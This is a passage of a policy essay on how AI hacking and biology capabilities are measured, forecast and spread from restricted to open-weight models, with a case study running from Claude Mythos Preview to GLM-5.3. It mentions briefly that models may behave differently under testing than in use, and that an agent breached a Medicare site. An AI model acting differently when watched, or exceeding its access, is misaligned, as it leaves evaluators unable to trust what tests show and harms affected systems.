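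If the model has open weights, its developer can no longer add safeguards when a new technique appears. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin below the level of ability known to be dangerous. The right size for this buffer is hard to determine. If later techniques can improve a model as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, a regulator would have to treat models as dangerous at a twentieth of the training compute thought necessary for dangerous capabilities, and most of the models this covered would probably be harmless.

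The amount of computing an ability requires also changes. According to Wei and colleagues, one group found that training a model to follow written instructions worked only with 68 billion weights or more, but another group soon got similar behaviour with 11 billion. A rule based on the size of the first model to show an ability will miss smaller models that acquire it later.

### Trends that changed speed

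AISI tracks models' hacking ability by estimating their time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for tasks completed 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that both did substantially better than either trend implied.

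The difference between the two estimates is large for anyone planning defences. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the time it takes to grow by a factor of *k* is

$$t = d \times \log_2 k.$$

Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is 24 months at the earlier rate and about 14 months at the later one. Defenders who relied on the earlier estimate would have expected eight-hour tasks about ten months too late. That delay is longer than the lag between closed and open models.

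AISI did not present either figure as a forecast. It had called 8 months an upper bound, and it said in May that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Part of the change may come from the period covered. The first estimate used results going back to 2023, while the second started in late 2024, when models that reason at length appeared. A curve fitted to past results may not continue, because it cannot include the effect of a training method that nobody has invented yet. AISI does not know whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

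### Forecasters' record

Experts who use their own judgement have also been surprised. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%. That score came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on scientific papers and mathematics. Google had prepared these texts to keep the formulas that ordinary cleaning often removes. Minerva also generated many answers to each problem and chose the most common one. Davidson and colleagues count both the further training and this way of choosing answers among the techniques that improve a model after its initial training, so a forecaster who looked only at the growth of computing would have missed them.

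A forecast about biology was wrong in a more worrying way, because AI seems to have reached the capability before the forecast was published. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and experienced forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most did not expect it before 2030. Tests run with SecureBio then indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

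These two cases are a biased sample, because people remember surprises better than forecasts that came close. The laboratory trial with novices also suggests that a test score is easier to achieve than the harm it is supposed to indicate. Still, the fact that specialists don't expect a result does not seem to be good evidence that it is years away.

### Tests that reach their limit

A test can show rapid progress only while it contains tasks that the best models fail. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

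METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software tasks, had the same problem. In May 2026 it said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Models also score at or near the maximum on several written tests, including the mathematics contests in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would take more than nine months to grow from 12 hours to 48. A test set whose longest tasks take 12 hours would hardly register that growth, and so would give little warning of it. AISI is building harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences. But measuring a time horizon requires knowing how long each task takes a human expert, and for a task that takes weeks, evaluators must either pay an expert for weeks of work or estimate the time. AISI measured expert completion times directly for just over a third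 of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

Testers can also look for the wrong thing. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly arises as a by-product of models getting generally better at programming and working independently. If so, a government that watched for companies training models to hack would miss some of the most capable models. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which would make even a well-chosen test less reliable.

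Developers usually learn about a new ability before outsiders do, because they can test a model during training and use it internally before release. Some share what they learn, as OpenAI did with Astra, but outsiders generally depend on the developer choosing to tell them.

A model's abilities can also change without a change of name, so testing each named model only once can miss new capabilities. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer version with the same name. The newer version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

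### What can be foreseen

The case against premise 4 is that progress looks much more regular when researchers average over many tasks. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and leaving out any one of the models before Mythos Preview changes this only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated nearly the same doubling time, 4.2 months, over about the same period from METR's results, which come from different tasks and cover software, a related but broader set of skills.

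In February 2026, a forecaster could have used this trend to predict that models would manage hacking tasks several times as long within a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived within about three months and exceeded the trend, so the forecaster would have correctly predicted improvement but underestimated its speed. Defenders would have been badly surprised only if they had assumed that progress could not outpace the trend.

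Some forecasts about dangerous capabilities have come true. OpenAI reached Anthropic's level of concern about biological weapons within months, as Adler had expected, and abilities like those of Mythos Preview spread as Anthropic had predicted. Both forecasts were about abilities that one company already had or could not rule out. Predicting the spread of such an ability is easier than predicting a new one, because the forecaster knows that the ability is possible and roughly what it requires.

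Nobody has shown a comparable record of predicting the details. Nobody could have predicted from the trend in time horizons that two companies would produce large jumps in April 2026, or which kinds of flaw their models could exploit. The randomness in small models suggests that even the developer may be unable to predict some of these details, at least until training is under way.

So premise 4 is too strong if it means that there is no warning at all. The general trend gives early warning that models will get better at hacking, but it fails the last of the four tests for a good indicator because it does not identify a model that a particular organisation must respond to. The dates it predicts can also be wrong by as much as the lag itself. Defenders can partly reduce this problem by planning for the earliest plausible date instead of the most likely one. In the example with eight-hour tasks,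 they would prepare for month 14 or sooner and accept that the work might be ten months early.

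## Whether society can respond in time

Planning for the earliest plausible date is useful only if defenders know how long their work will take. The fifth premise is that this work takes longer than the time available. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the leading models on hacking, and there is little specific warning before the leading models gain a capability. The premise is therefore true for defences that take years but not for those that take weeks, and many fall somewhere in between.

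### The parts of response time

A response has four parts. Somebody notices the capability, somebody with authority decides what to do about it, engineers or scientists build a defence, and people install it. The parts can overlap, but a delay in one usually holds up the next. For each part, the table gives an example of how long it has taken or how long a standard deadline allows.

| Part | Software | Biology |
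| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | 54 days for OpenAI to record its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare site | About a month from the first known COVID-19 cases to publication of the virus's genetic sequence |
| Deciding | 29 more days for OpenAI to tell the agency responsible | 18 months from an American order for DNA screening rules to the date they were due to apply |
| Building | 90 days, the time Google's Project Zero team normally gives a company to fix a flaw | 11 months from the sequence to the first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine after a large trial |
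| Installing | 30 days, the time Project Zero then gives users before it publishes the details | Another 11 months until half the world's population had received a dose |

Going by Project Zero's deadlines, it takes about four months after a flaw in well-maintained software is reported to fix it and install the fix, which is just inside the lag. The vaccines took 22 months to reach half the world, about three times the upper end of the lag.

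Work on a specific vaccine may also have to wait until after an attack, because a warning that AI models can help people make pathogens does not reveal which pathogen to vaccinate against. Designing a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 was quick. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March, nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a threat. Meeting that goal would save about seven months compared with 2020, but manufacturers would still have to make billions of doses.

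Defences that work against many pathogens can start earlier. One is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence matches a dangerous organism. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily for more than a decade, so the slow part is deciding to require it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to develop screening rules. The White House published them in April 2024, and they were due to take effect a year later, but only for buyers with federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace them.

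If governments stockpile protective equipment in advance, they can respond as quickly as they can deliver it. A good respirator filters out any airborne pathogen, so nobody has to identify the pathogen first. At an assumed $40 each, reusable respirators for 20 million essential workers would cost $800 million. Without a stockpile, factories have to expand production during the emergency, and in early 2020 hospitals ran short of protective equipment within weeks.

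### EternalBlue

In 2017 one of the worst cyber attacks on record used a Windows exploit that had become public only after a fix was available. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit, called EternalBlue, for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft published a fix on 14 March, and on 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted the stolen exploit online. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, a worm called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to copy itself from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

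WannaCry disrupted about a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. Microsoft had built a fix a month before the leak, and the health service's digital agency had sent alerts in March and April telling the trusts to install it, but installation was late.

A security researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm looked up before it ran. On 27 June, 105 days after the fix, another worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords, so one unpatched machine could expose patched ones on the same network.

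A simple model shows why the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines, has such a long tail. Suppose half of the machines that still lack a fix receive it every *h* days. The share still exposed after *t* days is

$$u(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

| Time for half the remaining machines to get the fix | Exposed after 59 days | Exposed after 105 days | Time until only 1% are exposed |
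| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 days | 7% | 0.8% | 100 days |
| 30 days | 26% | 9% | 199 days |
| 90 days | 63% | 45% | 598 days |

Even if half the remaining owners act every month, a quarter of the machines are still exposed when a worm arrives on day 59. In practice, exposure lasts longer because some machines never get the fix. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that critical infrastructure can go years or even decades without fixes. Operators may be unable to interrupt a system to update it, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or other equipment may work only with the old version.

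AI models help most with finding flaws and writing fixes, which were not the bottleneck in 2017. If models find ten times as many flaws, hospitals and water companies will have ten times as many fixes to install. Models could also speed up installation, for instance by testing whether a fix will break other software, but someone still has to agree to switch off a scanner or pump to install it.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

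Installing fixes is only one way to reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread. Bernardi and colleagues describe five stages, in which an AI capability is developed, spreads, is used, causes an initial harm, and has a wider impact. Controls on AI itself act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three. Adaptation can make harmful use less likely (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage after it has succeeded (remedy).

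One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a regional electricity grid.

- Avoidance includes agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers, and better detection of intruders who are still preparing an attack.
- Defence includes using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software, and networks through which operators tell one another about attacks.
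- Remedy includes backup power for hospitals, compensation, and drills for restarting the grid.

The three kinds of measure multiply one another's effect. If attackers make *N* attempts a year, each succeeds with probability *s*, and a success causes average damage *D*, the expected damage is

$$E = N \times s \times D.$$

If attackers make 20 attempts a year, 10% of them succeed and each success causes $500 million in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. Measures that halve all three numbers would cut this to $125 million, although no single measure comes close to stopping attacks.

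Some preparations for an attack on the power grid take longer than others. A grid operator can rehearse a restart this month without knowing which flaw an attacker will use. But replacing damaged transformers can take years, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, so operators have to order spares long before an attack.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out, and measuring whether it works. They call a society's capacity to do this its resilience. They warn that even good information may not lead to action, citing the decades it took to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and much of the policy debate is about how far to rely on each.

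### Keeping dangerous models from rogue actors

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote his paper with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. Their case is strongest for biology. Pathogens copy themselves, and a cure can take far longer to develop than a weapon, so a society that relied on adaptation might suffer a first attack that killed millions. Preventing a few groups from obtaining the means for such an attack would do much less harm.

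Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposed controls on those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, inspect data centres, and require chips to report roughly where they are. Developers would protect their models' weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, and check the identity of customers who want access to hazardous abilities. Countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. But they say that technologies which favour defence should spread widely.

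They also don't ask developers to keep out the most capable states. They think that would take years and drive away foreign researchers, who make up a large share of the staff at American AI companies. They expect rival powers to cooperate against terrorists out of self-interest, as the United States and Russia did when they secured nuclear and chemical weapons material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

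The main objection is that such controls get harder to enforce each year. Governments can find the huge computing clusters that the best models need, but any given ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, needs less and less computing. Toner compares this to a nuclear bomb needing less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with enough land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium, but smugglers already evade the controls on them.

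Hendrycks and colleagues concede that keeping models from rogue actors is not a permanent solution, but write that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The ban on publishing expert virologist models would be easier to enforce than a search for every small cluster, at least while only a few developers can train such a model.

### Using the adaptation buffer

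Toner expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, so she wants defenders to use the time before that happens. During this "adaptation buffer", defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do, which makes preparation much easier to plan and justify. She suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have equivalents, and planning for recovery from large cyber attacks. For biology, she suggests DNA screening, treatments that work against many pathogens, disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. She calls these suggestions a sketch because she is not an expert in either field.

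The buffer between a capability's first appearance and its spread to open models may be too short for society to respond. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of giving meaningful help. If open models followed with the usual delay, that buffer ran out before the end of the year. The American screening rules were in preparation before it began but did not last until it ended.

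Toner accepts that the strategy could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She still thinks making the most of any buffer is a better focus than restricting access.

Toner and supporters of strict controls may disagree less than it seems. She finds that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases of new capabilities by a year or two, which she could accept. Adding 12 months to a six-month lag would allow the 18 months that the screening rules were meant to take, but not the 22 months that COVID-19 vaccines took to reach half the world.

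### Resilience and the cost of control

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience and set a high bar for "extraordinary" interventions. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies that are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. By this standard, testing models before release is a fairly modest step, and they think it could give defenders useful time. Stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities would be much more intrusive, because it might require licences for model releases, a ban on some open weights, and limits on access even to closed models.

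They point to the American government's attempt to restrict encryption. Officials feared it would help criminals, so they imposed export controls, proposed built-in government access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A successful crackdown would have weakened the defences that almost everyone now uses.

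Their best evidence that open tools can favour defenders comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to find those that make it fail. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and can run the tools before releasing a product.

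The analogy with fuzzers is imperfect, since a fuzzer finds a fault but does not choose a target, break in and move through the network. Recent AI models can do much of that, so they help unskilled attackers in ways that fuzzers never did. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition either. They recall that early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage and that 15-year-olds took down major websites, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI.

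A more serious objection is that governments may not build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the record on it underwhelming. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. But they argue that a government that relies on restriction depends on a single barrier. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier would fail everywhere at once, and the damage would be greatest in a country that had neglected other defenses.

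### Wide access as a defence

Defenders of open release say that wide access makes society safer. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) admits that modified copies of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but argues that openness helps people find and fix flaws. It adds that closed models can also fail or be breached in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

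The letter had 25 signatories when The Indian Express reported on it in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. CBS News counted more than 70, and Willison (2026) counted 235 at the start of August in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose customers would suffer if the letter's argument were wrong.

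Commey's model of release decisions gives this position some support, because in it withholding an AI model slows ordinary defenders more than well-equipped adversaries. A hospital's security team or a volunteer who maintains free software is unlikely to be on a developer's list of trusted partners, but either could start work with an open model without asking anyone. However, wide access mainly helps people notice flaws and build fixes faster. It would have done little for the hospitals that already had Microsoft's fix in 2017 but had not installed it.

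In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control of their own systems. But he rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that capable models might let people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic weapons, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate COVID-19 vaccines.

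Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models. He points out that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or terrorists, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The letter also favours rigorous evaluation, but it calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a poor standard for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because the first demonstrated harm could be the pandemic itself. It is reasonable for most software, where developers can learn from small incidents and repair the product.

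The programmer who writes as antirez answers Amodei differently. He thinks the first serious AI incident will probably happen inside a leading developer while it tests a new model, and that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face makes the first claim plausible. But misuse by outsiders is a separate danger, and it could still be large even if an accident at a developer is likely.

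Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computing power, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones.

### Where the positions divide

Much of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the answer can differ from field to field for the same AI system. They think attackers generally have the advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Even after a defender finds a software flaw and fixes it, an attacker can still succeed through one neglected machine that hasn't received the fix.

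Hendrycks and colleagues agree that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be defended well. Its developer can use a strong model to find flaws in the code and send fixes to users within days. A water company with 20-year-old control software can't do this, even with access to the same model. In biology, defenders have to produce and distribute physical products to protect people. The case for wide access to strong models is therefore good for well-maintained software, weaker for old infrastructure and weakest for pathogens. Early access for selected defenders, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, helps mostly with well-maintained software.

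Toner and the supporters of stricter control disagree about the length of the buffer. Six months is enough time for a determined software company to respond, but not for a national vaccination programme. People who mainly fear cyber attacks can therefore reasonably prefer adaptation, while people who mainly fear pandemics have more reason to accept a long delay. Toner notes the popular suggestion that defenders could use the newest models to protect against older ones. She thinks this can work in some cases, but only if people are ready to put the newest model's work into practice.

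Enforcement across borders matters most to the proposal for strict controls, because if one country forbids a release and another allows it, everyone can download the model from the second. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan calls the search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage". He suggests that the United States and China adopt common guidelines on cyber, chemical and biological uses, share information about malicious users, and set up emergency lines. Since almost all the leading models come from these two countries, an agreement between them could cover most of the problem.

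Verifying it would be difficult. Michael O'Hanlon, in the same collection, notes that laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which require large, distinctive facilities, and that countries have never agreed on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Publication is an exception, because a developer can't release weights to the public in secret. Governments could therefore detect a breach of a ban on open release much more easily than secret training or theft, although by then it would be too late to reverse the release.

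Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the collection, recommends small practical steps before any ambitious treaty. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible, because it would be in China's interest too.

### The rules in late 2026

The American government considered measures against open models in mid-2026, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Over 200 startups wrote to officials in July to oppose an outright ban. On 15 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that restricts access to chips instead. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting computing power in third countries.

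Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule was due to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, which the government expected on 19 November.

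The rule could slow the training of new Chinese models, but it hardly affects people who want to run a published one. Even the very large Kimi K3 needs only about 18 such chips, and the rule doesn't cover a criminal gang in a country outside the list. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published only if they target the right chokepoints. The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its regulations did not cover the sale of computing services, and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

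The rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports makes no such exception for open models.

The duties that the European Union's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. They must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a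 developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not remove the copies of published weights that people already have.

The computing threshold may miss some capable open models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch estimates that training it took a little over half the computing set by the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the model first.

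China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to services offered to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures contain no general ban on publishing weights. A non-binding government framework from September 2025 warns about risks from open models and about AI that spreads knowledge of weapons. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so restrictions on publication in China would probably lengthen the lag more than similar restrictions in the United States or the EU.

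## A test case: from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In 2026 a dangerous capability, building working exploits without human help, spread from a restricted model to a public one in less than five months, so its history can serve as a test of the five premises. AI models were already fairly good at finding flaws, but building an exploit used to take so much time and expertise that few attackers could do it.

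### The restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, a model two months older. The comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web programs, all of which Firefox's developers had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

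In a broader test, each model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded each attempt from 1 to 5 by the worst failure it caused, with 5 meaning full control of what the program does. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated targets. This success rate is low, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts may need only one success.

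The attempts were also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model greatly increases what people without such training can do, though engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners.

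How the capability first appeared fits premise 4 well. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to build exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work. A month before the announcement, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true, but it didn't indicate how soon this would change with the newest model.

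Outsiders also lacked the means to measure the change. According to Anthropic, no public test of exploit-building was hard enough for Mythos Preview when the company announced the model. Two suitable tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, came out soon after. Epoch AI later combined about 15 hacking tests into one index and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside knew about it, and Hyperdimensional's April essay *New Sages Unrivalled* puts the head start at about six weeks. Most defenders therefore got their first warning about six weeks after the model already existed.

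### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the company committed $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in cash donations.

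After a month and a half, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

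Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the status, as of 22 May, of the serious flaws from that scan.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checks showed they were real | 1,587 |
| The checks confirmed the high or critical rating | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to the software's maintainers | 530 |
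| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

Nine out of ten of the flaws that people checked were real. The main problem was that there were too few people to check the flaws, report them and write the fixes. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

If the 75 fixes took about six weeks, the other 455 reported flaws would take another nine months at the same rate. Anthropic expected the work to speed up because most of the reports were less than 90 days old. It had also probably missed some fixes that maintainers never announced. Companies that fix their own code are also much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers using a new Anthropic security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

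The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the programme a fantastic public relations move, complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and finds something "fishy" about the data. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, because publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, but outsiders therefore have to take many of its numbers on trust. Schneier may also be right about finding flaws, because the tests on which Mythos Preview stood out mostly measure how well a model can exploit them.

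Even by Anthropic's figures, Glasswing supports a limited version of premise 5. Defenders found flaws very quickly once they had the model, but the slowest part of their response depended on people, and free access to a better model did little to speed that part up.

### Less than five months

Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos Preview back did not bind its competitors. In April, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that it was "not a special model" and that other companies would soon have equally capable ones, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a closed model, reached about the same level within weeks. The Decoder reports that it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error.

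The first open-weight model with a similar ability to build exploits was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Axios reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards, and only selected security partners had access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that puts very few limits on their use.

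| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement of Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 5 May | Anthropic's chief executive forecasts how long Chinese developers will need | 28 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights | 143 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment | 163 |
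| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests | 175 |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about 4.7 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which supports premise 2. The case also supports premise 3. Z.ai acknowledged in advance that it would be unable to control how people used or changed the model once its weights were public, and within days several developers had released altered versions.

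Anthropic's leaders had foreseen the spread but expected it to take longer. At an event on 5 May, Dario Amodei said that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months" behind Mythos and that defenders had roughly that long to fix the flaws it had found, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Anthropic CEO warns of cyber moment of danger*. Six months from that day was 5 November, and Z.ai published the weights about ten weeks before then. Even if the six months are counted from 7 April, the weights came out more than a month before they ended. Clark had predicted that there would be open Chinese models with these abilities within a year and a half. He was right, but anyone who had planned on having the full 18 months would have been more than a year late.

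Amodei's forecast was reasonable, and it was faster than a simple projection would have been. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and open models usually trail by four to seven months, they would have reached its level 11 to 14 months later. GLM-5.3 may have arrived sooner because Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Anthropic came across the ability as a by-product of general progress, but a follower that already knows an ability is possible can train for it directly.

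Another Chinese company, the security firm 360, may have matched Mythos sooner. It said in June that it had done so with a system that combined AI models with security data and automated tools, but Baptista and Chen report that nobody had independently verified the claim. The system was also a specialised product, whereas GLM-5.3 is a general programming model that anyone can download.

Outside testers gave no useful warning that an open model was about to reach this level. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 built a full exploit in the British and American institutes' July tests. Someone following those results would have seen no open model succeed until Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3, two weeks before releasing the weights. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the release, and Anthropic published its own about a month after the release.

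Lawfare argues that trying to keep such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on making their systems more secure. The dates support the first claim if winning means keeping the capability closed permanently. But defenders had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of a comparable model, and they used that time for the kind of work Lawfare recommends.

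### How closely GLM-5.3 matched Mythos

In Anthropic's ExploitBench comparison, GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. If the two models were equally good and the attempts were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time.

In the second test, which was Anthropic's own, the models had to take full control of a program. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. This difference could also easily be due to chance. But GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks only about 1.7% of the time, so GLM-5.3 probably has an ability that these four lack or have to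 a much smaller degree.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model on real software. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 spent about a day looking for unknown flaws in a browser and combined several of them into a working exploit, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. Security researchers directed the work, and they know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is wrong, so these experiments don't show that a beginner could do the same.

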